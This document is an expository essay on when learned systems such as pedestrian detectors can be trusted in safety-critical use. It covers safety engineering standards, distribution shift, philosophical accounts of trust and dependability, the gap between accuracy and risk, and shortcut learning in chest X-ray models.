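# Trustworthy AI in safety-critical use

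## Safety-critical systems and machine learning

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiotherapy machines and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. For decades the software in such systems has consisted of rules written by programmers, and engineers have developed strict methods for checking those rules. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a program's internal numbers until its output fits a large collection of examples. Learned systems, or learned components when they are part of a larger system, now interpret camera images in driverless cars and scans in hospitals, tasks for which hand-written rules never worked well. Researchers who study trustworthy AI in safety-critical use ask when anyone would be justified in letting lives depend on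 such software, and what evidence could show it.

A pedestrian detector in a driverless car, for example, is a learned component that takes each image from the car's camera and returns a box around every person in it, with a confidence score for each box. Other software then uses the boxes to decide whether to brake.

### Harm, risk and safety

Safety engineers give several everyday words fixed meanings. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a software-controlled system, a hazard is usually a state the system can get into, such as a car travelling towards a person whom the detector has missed.

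Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same mistake by the detector can therefore carry different risks. If it misses a person while the vehicle is moving at walking pace on a closed test track, the person can step aside, but the same mistake at 50 km/h at a city crossing may kill them.

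The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Safety is never absolute, because every product keeps some residual risk after its designers have done what they can. The guide describes the popular idea that a safe thing protects its user from all hazards as a misunderstanding. It advises against the word "safe" where readers might take it for a guarantee, and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

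How much risk is acceptable is partly a social question. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft, for which the tolerable risk differs between commercial and military service. The Wright brothers accepted a risk that no airline passenger would accept today. Setting the limit on risk too high leads to deaths, while setting it too low can stop a useful technology before it matures.

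Commercial aviation shows how far engineering can reduce risk. IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, counted five fatal accidents in 32.2 million flights in 2022 and put the fatality risk at 0.11 per million flights. This measure weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half an accident. The 2022 figure is equivalent to about three and a half crashes without survivors. IATA calculates that a person would have to fly every day for 25,214 years, on average, to be in such a crash.

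The National Academies committee quotes the 0.11 figure as applying to jets, but in IATA's *2022 Full Year Accident Update* (2023) it covers all aircraft types. The figure was 0.03 for jets and 0.73 for turboprops. Because fatal crashes are rare, the overall figure also swings from year to year, so one good year is weak evidence of anything. IATA (2026) reports 0.06 for 2024 and 0.17 for 2025, against a five-year average of 0.12. Two crashes accounted for more than 77% of the deaths on board in 2025.

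### How engineers assure conventional software

Assurance means both justified confidence that a system will do what its users require and the work that produces this confidence. The work starts with the whole system. Engineers list its hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide how much they must reduce it, and divide the reduction among the subsystems.

A safety integrity level, or SIL, expresses how demanding a subsystem's safety target is. The levels typically run from SIL 1, the least critical, to SIL 4, for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The National Academies committee gives the example of traffic lights at a junction, which could require SIL 1, and an airliner's electronic flight controls, which could require SIL 4. At higher levels, developers must build in more redundancy, test more rigorously and accept tighter limits on design and operation. The general standard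 for this work is IEC 61508, and particular industries have their own, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62425 for railway signalling and DO-178C for aircraft software.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe describes how software is developed in civil aviation. Developers begin with written requirements and with safety analyses that identify hazards and the ways parts can fail. From these they derive a specification, which states exactly what output the software must give for each input. In Goodloe's formal definition, a program S is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where the starting conditions ψ hold, it terminates in a state where the required result φ holds.

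For a simple automatic brake that works by radar and hand-written rules, ψ might be that the radar reports an obstacle at distance *d* while the car moves at speed *v*, and φ that the brake signal is on exactly when *d* is shorter than the stopping distance at *v*. Once written down, φ also defines a malfunction as any behaviour that violates it. Goodloe calls a requirement that engineers can refine this far an actionable specification, and his whole argument depends on whether one exists.

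Programmers then turn the specification into code, and at every step they must demonstrate traceability, a documented link back to the original requirements and safety analyses. A reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to the lines that fulfil it. The coding rules are deliberately conservative. For instance, they disallow recursion and dynamic memory allocation to keep the program's resource use within known bounds.

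Testing has to show that the software meets each requirement, does nothing unintended and tolerates the faults identified in the safety analysis. To judge how thorough the tests are, engineers measure how much of the code the tests run. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires tests that reach every entry and exit point of the code and make every decision, and every condition within a decision, both true and false. If the radar brake also checks whether the driver is already braking, the tests must include near and far obstacles, both with and without the driver braking.

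Throughout development, a team separate from the designers and programmers reviews the work. This team handles verification, which checks the software against its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification was right for the purpose. Engineers often draw the process as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation climbing on the right. The drawing reflects the fact that an error is far cheaper to fix during requirements analysis than late in the design.

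### Training, testing and distribution shift

Developers train a pedestrian detector through supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers instead of following hand-written rules. People draw a box around every pedestrian in a large number of street images, and these boxes are the labels. The detector is a deep neural network, a calculation in many layers whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

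A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on an image. It adds a penalty for each person missed, each box around something that is not a person, and each box in the wrong place. Training consists of changing the parameters, in many small steps, so as to reduce the average loss over the training data:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here θ stands for all the parameters, xᵢ for the i-th of n training images, yᵢ for its labels, f_θ(xᵢ) for the network's output on that image, and ℓ for the loss on it. Training rarely brings L to zero. Even if it did, the network could still fail on images outside the training data, which are the ones it has to handle on the road.

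Developers therefore hold back some labelled images from training and measure the finished detector's errors on this test set. The result is a fair estimate of the detector's errors in use only if the test images resemble those the car will encounter or, in statistical terms, if both come from the same probability distribution. A high test score cannot confirm this, because developers usually draw the test and training images from the same collection, so both sets have the same gaps.

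Distribution shift is a mismatch between a system's training data and the conditions in which it is used. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes. First, the training data may cover parts of the intended operating conditions poorly, as when a detector trained mostly in sunshine has to work in snow. Second, the training data may include simulated scenes, which differ from real streets but are often needed because real recordings of dangerous situations are scarce. Third, the mix of situations may change, so that cases that were rare in training become common.

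A system's error rate can rise without any change to the model when the conditions of use differ from those in its test set. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night, and 5% of the pedestrians in its test set appear at night. Its overall miss rate on the test set is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. If a taxi company then runs the cars mainly after dark, so that 80% of the pedestrians they encounter appear at night, the miss rate becomes 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 1.6%, which is eight times as high. The same thing happens in medicine when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university clinic with a very different mix of patients.

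A small change in conditions can make a machine-learning system perform much worse. The National Academies committee describes a drone race in which a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions won easily.

### Where the conventional chain breaks

Some of the conventional method still applies to machine learning. Engineers can write requirements for the car as a whole, such as that it must stop for people on a crossing, and they can analyse its hazards. But they have trouble turning such a requirement into a specification for the detector, because they would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including children, people in wheelchairs, people carrying umbrellas and people half hidden behind vans. Goodloe gives a similar example, asking how a developer with many gigabytes of photographs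 would specify a hummingbird.

According to the National Academies committee, the specification for each learned component is a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. For images that fall between the examples, safety depends on the hope that the network interpolates sensibly, giving an image between two examples an answer between theirs. The data can also contain accidental patterns that nobody meant as requirements. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears, a rule that a written specification would be unlikely to include.

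A neural network also lacks a traceable link from requirements to code. Programmers can check its source code in the usual way, but this code only describes layers of arithmetic and could serve just as well for finding tumours or traffic signs. The parameter values make the network a pedestrian detector. No line of code or identifiable group of parameters corresponds to "detect people in wheelchairs", so a reviewer cannot trace that requirement to the part of the network that implements it.

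The usual measure of test thoroughness is also of little use for neural networks. Conventional coverage counts the branches in a program's logic that the tests run, and a neural network has few branches of interest. Researchers have proposed measuring the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. That leaves the error count on a held-back test set, which at best supports a statistical argument about images like those in the set. Conventional testing aims to show that a program has no unintended behaviour, and the error count cannot show this.

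Goodloe considers assurance possible for some uses of machine learning. When engineers already know how to build a system conventionally, they can write an actionable specification and require the learned version to meet it. He cites ACAS Xu, which warns of aircraft collisions and recommends manoeuvres to avoid them. Assurance is hardest for perception, where demand for machine learning is also greatest because no conventional method works well.

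### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee set out to close this gap between machine learning and safety engineering. Its study covers physical systems under computer control, such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not chatbots. It describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the breaks in the chain come from how developers build learned components, so more accurate components would still have them.

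The National Academies committee calls Finding 1-1 the most important in its report. It says that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile if machine learning is to fulfil its promise in performance and safety. Machine learning researchers have concentrated on how well a component scores in isolation. Safety engineers think in terms of whole systems, specifications and modes of failure, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. The committee sees minimal interaction between the two groups and says machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but they fit the technical picture, because machine learning research usually relies on test-set scores, which do not answer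 a safety reviewer's questions about requirements and traceability.

The committee names five properties of machine learning that make the integration difficult:

- Training reduces errors without eliminating them, so a learned component's output stays approximate, with error rates far above the failure rates that critical subsystems must meet.
- A learned model is unreliable on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and for camera images, each of which differs from every other in most of its pixels, it is hard even to define what "coverage" means.
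- Existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a given new input, although a car on public roads is certain to meet novel objects and situations.
- The internal workings of a large network are so hard to understand that engineers cannot inspect it for gaps and errors as they would inspect ordinary code.
- Small changes to an image or to the physical scene, if an adversary chooses them well, can cause large mistakes, as when an alteration invisible to the human eye led AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label a school bus an ostrich.

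## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude a person takes towards someone, or perhaps something, they depend on. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will behave in a certain way. Trustworthiness means deserving trust. Passengers in a driverless car rely on its pedestrian detector even if they have never heard of it. Philosophers disagree about whether passengers can also trust it, and so about what "trustworthy AI" can mean.

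*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024), a software engineering paper, draws a simpler distinction between trustworthiness, which depends on designing a system to behave safely and securely, and trust, which depends on whether people accept it. A car maker could increase trust in this sense with an advertising campaign, without changing the software.

### Betrayal and disappointment

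The philosopher Annette Baier noticed that people often rely on others they do not trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may rely on poisoners' fear of the new security guards. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier argues that trusting people means depending on their good will towards oneself, and not only on their habits, fears or interests.

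Baier's best-known example concerns Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed their trust, because they were relying only on his regular habits. As a first approximation, Baier therefore describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will or lack of good will. Such trust is reasonable if there is good reason to be confident of the other person's good will, or at least no good reason to expect ill will or indifference.

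Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, something A values. B usually has some discretion, within limits, in looking after C. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps those limits and acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well. It makes little sense to ask whether someone is trustworthy without saying what they would be trusted with. This part of Baier's analysis applies to machines too, even if the part about good will does not.

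### Ryan's argument

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines that asked for trustworthiness in the people and organisations behind AI and also in the technology itself. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to including the technology. His argument has seven steps:

1. To trust B to do something, A must be confident that B will do it, must believe that B is competent to do it, and must be vulnerable to what B does.
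2. It must also be possible for B to betray A, and not merely to disappoint A.
3. Betrayal is possible only where A credits B with a certain kind of motive, either good will towards A or a commitment to doing what B ought to do.
4. To act from good will, B must be moved by the fact that A is counting on B, which requires feelings.
5. To have a commitment of the relevant kind, B must understand what A expects, and it must be appropriate to blame B for falling short.
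6. AI has no feelings and cannot bear moral responsibility.
7. Nobody can therefore trust AI, and AI cannot deserve a trust that nobody could place in it. People can only rely on it.

Ryan grants that AI can satisfy the three conditions in step 1. Some theorists hold that these conditions are enough for trust, a view known as the rational account, but Ryan thinks they describe only reliance. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him, which Ryan considers plainly wrong.

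Another of his examples, taken from the philosopher Herman Tavani, involves a driverless car with a robot chauffeur. The owner's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to run a red light, and it refuses. The owner feels let down, but Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no other choice.

Ryan also worries that if people treat software as something that can keep or break trust, a manufacturer may find it easier to blame the software for a crash. He would instead say "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them.

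The argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, such as detecting pedestrians. Hardly anyone would say a pedestrian detector has feelings or moral responsibility, so Ryan's critics tend to attack steps 2 and 3, which are claims about what "trust" means.

### Trust without good will

One reply appeals to ordinary language. People say they trust their own car because it is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust a neighbour's old car that has not passed a safety test in years. *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to commentators, points out that anyone who ties trust to betrayal has to explain why so many people mistakenly think they trust or distrust cars. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* explains talk of trusting a car or an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. People would speak the same way on either view, so ordinary usage cannot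 settle the matter.

The philosophers Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. According to the summary in *Beyond the algorithm*, they derive an artefact's obligations from its functions, which come from its designers' intentions and from its history of successful performance. Good will can add to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. A pedestrian detector's designers meant it to find people, so the more strongly it is disposed to find them, the more trustworthy it is. Ryan could answer that "obligation" here just means function, and that a strong disposition to perform one's function is simply reliability.

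*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) replaces good will with a contract, meaning any stated or implied behaviour that the user counts on. An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. If the person sees no risk, there is no trust. The contract also depends on context, since a medical classifier may do well on samples like its training data and badly on others, although its job looks the same.

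To show why the contract must be explicit, they imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that the model is usually right about one recognisable group of cases and usually wrong about the rest. Its accuracy has not changed, but users now know when to believe it. Similarly, a detector that misses many people at night but very few by day might be acceptable for a daytime taxi service, provided the operator knows this.

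On this account, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To check this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes with the model, the more of it was warranted. If a passenger trusts a car because of its handsome dashboard display, that trust is unwarranted even if the car's detector is excellent, because the passenger would trust the car just as much if the detector got worse.

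*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) cautions that people's belief that an AI system will keep a contract can rest on reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness, so contractual trust is not automatically appropriate. Jacovi and colleagues also limit the word "trust" to automation to which the user attributes intent, and call the rest reliance. Few passengers attribute intent to a detector in the braking system, so in this vocabulary, as in Ryan's, they rely on it. The useful parts of the account, which are the explicit contract, the capability to keep it and the causal test, apply equally well whether the relationship is called trust or reliance.

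### Trusting the makers

Ryan argues that trust belongs with the people and organisations behind a machine. Ryan gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on the website and its algorithms to work but trust the company to treat them fairly. A passenger in a driverless car could likewise trust the manufacturer to have tested the detector honestly and the regulator to have checked the results.

Placing trust in the makers rather than the machine rightly holds them responsible, but good will is not enough to make a car safe. A conscientious manufacturer may still not know how often its detector misses people in heavy rain. The manufacturer and the regulator also rely on the detector when they allow it onto the road, and they need grounds for doing so. Anyone who takes this view must still specify what evidence the makers should have.

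### Justified reliance in recent work

Several recent papers examine when reliance on an AI system is justified, or build trustworthiness into the definition of the system. Developers change a system's internal make-up when they retrain its models, and Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks when the result is still the same system. He argues that two AI systems are identical, as systems of a certain kind, if they perform the same technical function, meet the same trustworthiness criteria and keep compatible levels of trustworthiness. If a pedestrian detector became much worse at night after an update, it would count as a different system, even if it ran in the same car under the same product name. Anyone who wanted to apply evidence about the old detector to the new one would then need a new argument for doing so.

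Evidence can also go out of date when the world changes. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The successful check stays in the agent's working text and is still true of the old draft, but the agent is not justified in relying on it for the new one. The paper formally defines a step as justified only if the claim it uses is supported, the evidence is current, the agent has authority to act, and the proposed change to the world passes its own check.

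They also prove that a safeguard with limited observations can accept every acceptable case and reject every other case only if situations that produce the same observations always call for the same decision. If a person in dark clothes and an empty road produce the same camera image, no check on that image can be right about both. However, the theory assumes knowledge of the domain and does not establish that this knowledge is correct. Developers can write down most of what matters for a passport form, but not for street scenes, as Goodloe's hummingbird example illustrates.

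*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) considers professionals who use AI-generated text in their own reasoning. Accuracy alone does not justify this kind of reliance, since a user may accept a correct answer merely because it sounds confident. The paper sets three further conditions: the system must communicate the limits of its competence, users must be able to inspect and contest its output, and the system must not discount the knowledge and experience of the people it serves.

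These conditions suit a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis better than a passenger in a driverless car, who has no time to contest a detection made a second before impact. Engineers have to do that inspection in advance. Karnatak and colleagues also describe their framework as a statement of principle, not a measuring instrument, so it does not specify how much humility or access is enough.

### Four combinations and an oracle

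Since people can misjudge a system in either direction, trust and trustworthiness can combine in four ways.

| | The detector is trustworthy | The detector is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Passengers trust it** | They use a safe service. | They take a greater risk than they realise. |
| **Passengers do not trust it** | They give up a safe service. | They avoid a dangerous one. |

Two of the four combinations of trust and trustworthiness are mistakes. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that people often trust deceivers and often fail to trust those who deserve it. In engineering, too much trust leads people to misuse a machine, and too little leads them not to use it. Distrust of a bad detector is useful because it keeps people out of a car that relies on it.

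The table doesn't show people's reasons. If the detector is good, a safety engineer who has studied its failures for years belongs in the top left cell, and so does the passenger who admires the dashboard display, though the passenger is there by luck.

In a thought experiment that separates the definitions further, a sealed box, or oracle, indicates whether the road ahead is clear. It has been right every time so far. Nobody knows how it works, whether its makers have altered it, or whether tomorrow's roads will resemble those on which it has been right, so nobody has grounds to expect it to stay right. Is it trustworthy?

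- For Baier and Ryan the question does not arise, since the oracle has no good will and no responsibilities. Ryan could call it reliable, because he takes judgements of reliability to rest on past performance.
- Sociologists, according to Jacovi and colleagues, call people trustworthy if they did not betray the trust placed in them. A definition of this kind, applied to the oracle, would make it trustworthy so far.
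- Jacovi and colleagues themselves look at causes, so for them the oracle is trustworthy if it is in fact capable of keeping its contract. It may be, but nobody can tell.

None of these answers helps someone who has to decide whether to connect the oracle to the brakes. Kant's neighbours had better grounds for using him as a clock, because he lived nearby and they knew his habits were fixed. A perfect record is evidence about the future only if there is reason to think that the mechanism and the conditions will stay much the same. The same condition applies to computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable computing process can justify belief in its results even if nobody can follow its workings. For safety-critical use, a definition of trustworthiness must therefore require grounds for expecting good behaviour to continue, as well as the good behaviour itself.

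### Lists of qualities

Official documents usually define trustworthy AI by listing the qualities it should have. The European expert group's 2019 guidelines set seven requirements. People must remain able to make their own decisions and oversee the system. The system must be robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, and serve society and the environment. Someone must also be accountable for it. The guidelines are voluntary, unlike the legal duties in the later EU AI Act.

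The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. It calls for AI that is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities.

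The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European expert group, attacked its guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only humans can be trustworthy, and a marketing story invented by industry. He had also helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the group gave way to industry pressure and reduced them to "critical concerns".

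The conceptual part of this objection repeats Ryan's argument, and a change of vocabulary would answer it. Zanotti and three other philosophers defend the existing vocabulary in *Keep Trusting!* (2024). They argue that trustworthiness need not be defined the same way for machines as for people, and that the definition for machines can combine reliability with qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African philosophical traditions, takes a middle position, holding that such criteria are essential but that genuine trust also needs a continuing moral relationship with the people affected.

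Metzinger's political complaint is harder to answer, because it is easy to claim credit for following a list that sets no limits. The European guidelines ask for "a high level of accuracy", but a manufacturer and a crash victim's family may disagree about what counts as high. As a partial remedy, Jacovi and colleagues suggest turning each requirement into a contract that somebody can check. They matched the European requirements with the documents and explanation methods available in 2020, and found both for resilience to attack but neither for "fallback plan and general safety", which is probably the item of most interest to a safety engineer.

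The lists of requirements for trustworthy AI have the clear advantage of covering harms other than physical injury. For example, a driverless car films everyone it passes, and the company could sell the recordings even if the car's pedestrian detector were perfectly safe. Fairness can also affect safety, if the detector finds adults more reliably than children. However, the lists do not specify how well a system must meet each requirement, or how to judge a system that is excellent on six requirements and dangerous on the seventh.

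### Dependability

Computer engineers had a concept of justified reliance well before the current debate. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, 2004) defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The service is the system's behaviour as its user perceives it, and the user is another system that interacts with it. The braking software is therefore a user of the pedestrian detector, and the detector's service is the stream of bounding boxes it sends to that software. Trust in this sense does not require an expectation of good will, since software can depend on a service without one.

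A service failure occurs when the service departs from what the system is meant to do. This can happen because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The second case matters a great deal for machine learning, where training examples take the place of a written specification. If nobody labelled people lying on the road, a detector may match every label in its data and still fail when someone is lying there.

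*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses dependability as an umbrella term for reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. It divides the threats to dependability into faults, errors and failures. In a driverless car, the fault might be a lack of night-time images in the training data, the error might be the vision system detecting nothing while a person is crossing, and the failure might be the car not braking.

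Developers can deal with faults in four ways. They can prevent faults by collecting night-time images from the start, or remove them by testing the detector at night and retraining it. They can tolerate faults by adding a radar that triggers the brakes on its own. They can also forecast faults by estimating how many misses remain and how serious these are likely to be.

Dependability has several attributes, like a list of qualities, but its definition also includes the word "justifiably", a condition the oracle cannot meet. Dependability does not cover privacy or most questions of fairness, so it cannot replace the European or American lists as a standard for AI in general. It is the better starting point for the narrower question of when to let lives depend on a machine, but engineers also need the idea of tolerable risk from the ISO/IEC guide to decide how much risk is acceptable.

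### A working definition

For safety-critical use, trustworthiness can be understood as warranted reliance for a stated task, in stated conditions, at a stated level of risk. A learned system S is trustworthy for a task T, in conditions C, at a risk level r, if

current evidence justifies the claim that risk(S performing T in C) ≤ r.

The task corresponds to Baier's C, the thing that one person entrusts to another, and to the contract in the account by Jacovi and colleagues. The conditions are needed because a system can fulfil its contract in one setting and break it in another. The risk level sets a test that a system can fail, which a list of qualities alone does not. The requirement for evidence comes from the definition of dependability, and the word "current" guards against the mistake that Oma's agent could make.

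Ryan could accept this definition under the name "reliable AI", as long as the people who make the claim remain responsible for it. The definition is stricter than the capability that Jacovi and colleagues require. Even an oracle that will never fail does not meet it until someone finds grounds for expecting its success to last. A system can also stop being trustworthy without any change to its software, for example if a city fills with electric scooters that were absent from the test data.

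A manufacturer might claim that when its pedestrian detector is used for emergency braking on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, missed pedestrians result in no more than one injury per 100 million kilometres. If the evidence supports this claim, the detector is trustworthy for that use. The same detector may be untrustworthy an hour after sunset.

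## Average accuracy and dependability

A claim that an AI system is trustworthy in safety-critical use needs a limit on the system's risk. Machine learning developers usually report how often a system is right, and that accuracy alone is not enough to work out the risk.

Accuracy is an average over test cases:

A = (1/n) · Σᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the system is right on the i-th of n cases and 0 if it is wrong, so every case counts the same. Risk is a sum over scenarios:

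R = Σₛ P(s) · H(s)

Each s is a system failure, such as missing a person who steps out from behind a van. P(s) is the probability of that failure in an hour of driving, and H(s) is the severity of the harm.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors for a car are tested on 10,000 people, 9,900 on the pavement and 100 in the road. One detector misses ten people on the pavement, and the other misses ten in the road. Both are 99.9% accurate, but the second misses one in ten of the people the car is most likely to hit.

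Ordinary training makes this kind of trade because it minimises average loss. The National Academies committee notes that learning algorithms tend to accept more errors on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones. Developers can counter this by penalising dangerous errors more heavily in the loss function, and the committee wants them to set a separate error target for each scenario. They would still have to know how often each scenario occurs, which varies from city to city. The committee therefore proposes research on training systems to keep R below the tolerable level across a range of scenario frequencies. It concedes that a single model built for all of them may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

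### One accuracy figure, two failure rates

Accuracy also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose a pedestrian detector processes ten frames a second and is 99.9% accurate per frame, meaning it misses a visible person in one frame out of 1,000. The car passes ten pedestrians an hour, and each is in view for five seconds, or 50 frames. A single missed frame does no harm, because the next one arrives a tenth of a second later, but five misses in a row are dangerous.

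If the errors are independent, a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. The chance of missing five particular frames is then 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. A run of five can start at any of the first 46 frames, so

dangerous runs per hour ≈ 10 × 46 × 10⁻¹⁵ = 4.6 × 10⁻¹³

or about 5 in 10¹³ hours.

Suppose instead that the detector detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in every frame where they appear and misses the other one in every frame. It still misses one frame in 1,000, so its accuracy is still 99.9%. But the car meets 1,000 pedestrians in 100 hours, so the danger arises once in 100 hours, about 20 billion times as often as before.

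Most of the damage comes from the first bit of dependence. Keep the average at one miss per 1,000 frames, and let q be the chance that a miss follows a miss. The number of dangerous runs per hour is then

10 × 0.001 × q⁴ × (1 + 45(1 − q))

where q⁴ is the chance that a miss continues for four more frames, and the last bracket counts the places where a run can begin.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (q) | Average time between dangerous runs |
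|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 2 trillion hours |
| 10% | 24,000 hours |
| 50% | 68 hours |
| 100% (whole pedestrians missed) | 100 hours |

The result is slightly worse at 50% than at 100%, because the same number of missed frames is split into more separate runs, and enough of those runs still last at least five frames.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because successive frames show the same network the same person in the same coat and light. A test on shuffled single images cannot measure q. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies committee, the perception system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking. The system had detected something where she was, but its errors persisted from one moment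 to the next.

### The gap between 95% and one in a billion

The National Academies committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark in which networks name the object in a photograph, whereas safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee calls the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

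This comparison mixes units. The 5% refers to errors per image. The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹, but IEC 61508, the standard it cites, expresses its targets for continuously operating systems as dangerous failures per hour. The long percentage also has one nine too many for a rate of 10⁻⁹. The 5% is out of date, since the committee puts the best ImageNet error below 3% in another chapter of its report.

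At ten images a second, a 5% error rate means 1,800 wrong images an hour. The number of dangerous failures depends on how the errors cluster and how the rest of the car handles them. In the example above, an accuracy of about 99.5% per image would be enough to keep dangerous runs below 10⁻⁹ per hour if errors were independent. If the detector instead misses a pedestrian in every image, it can miss no more than one pedestrian in 10¹⁰ to meet the same limit, which requires an accuracy of 99.99999999%, coincidentally the same as the committee's figure.

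The arithmetic does not support the claim as stated, but a weaker version holds. A better average does not guarantee less clustering, so anyone claiming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs separate evidence about clustering. The word "alone" also matters, because a second sensor that fails for different reasons can break up a run of misses. The committee concludes that designers must plan for substantial uncertainty in perception. "Essentially impossible" is an expert judgement, since no theorem rules out a learned component that reaches the target.

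The clustering has causes, and researchers have studied several of them in medicine, where hospitals provide natural test sites.

### Shortcuts in X-ray images

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it, such as snow in pictures of bears. A detector that recognises people partly by the stripes of a pedestrian crossing under their feet may miss someone who crosses the road elsewhere, and may do so in every frame.

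Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

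A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861. A network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospitals. When tested on each hospital separately, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

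To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on new images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana, because it had learned a pattern that helped only with patients from those two hospitals.

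Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the uncertainty range for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at one of the two large sources did significantly worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana. Overall, performance fell in three of five comparisons. The researchers could not separate all the differences between the hospitals.

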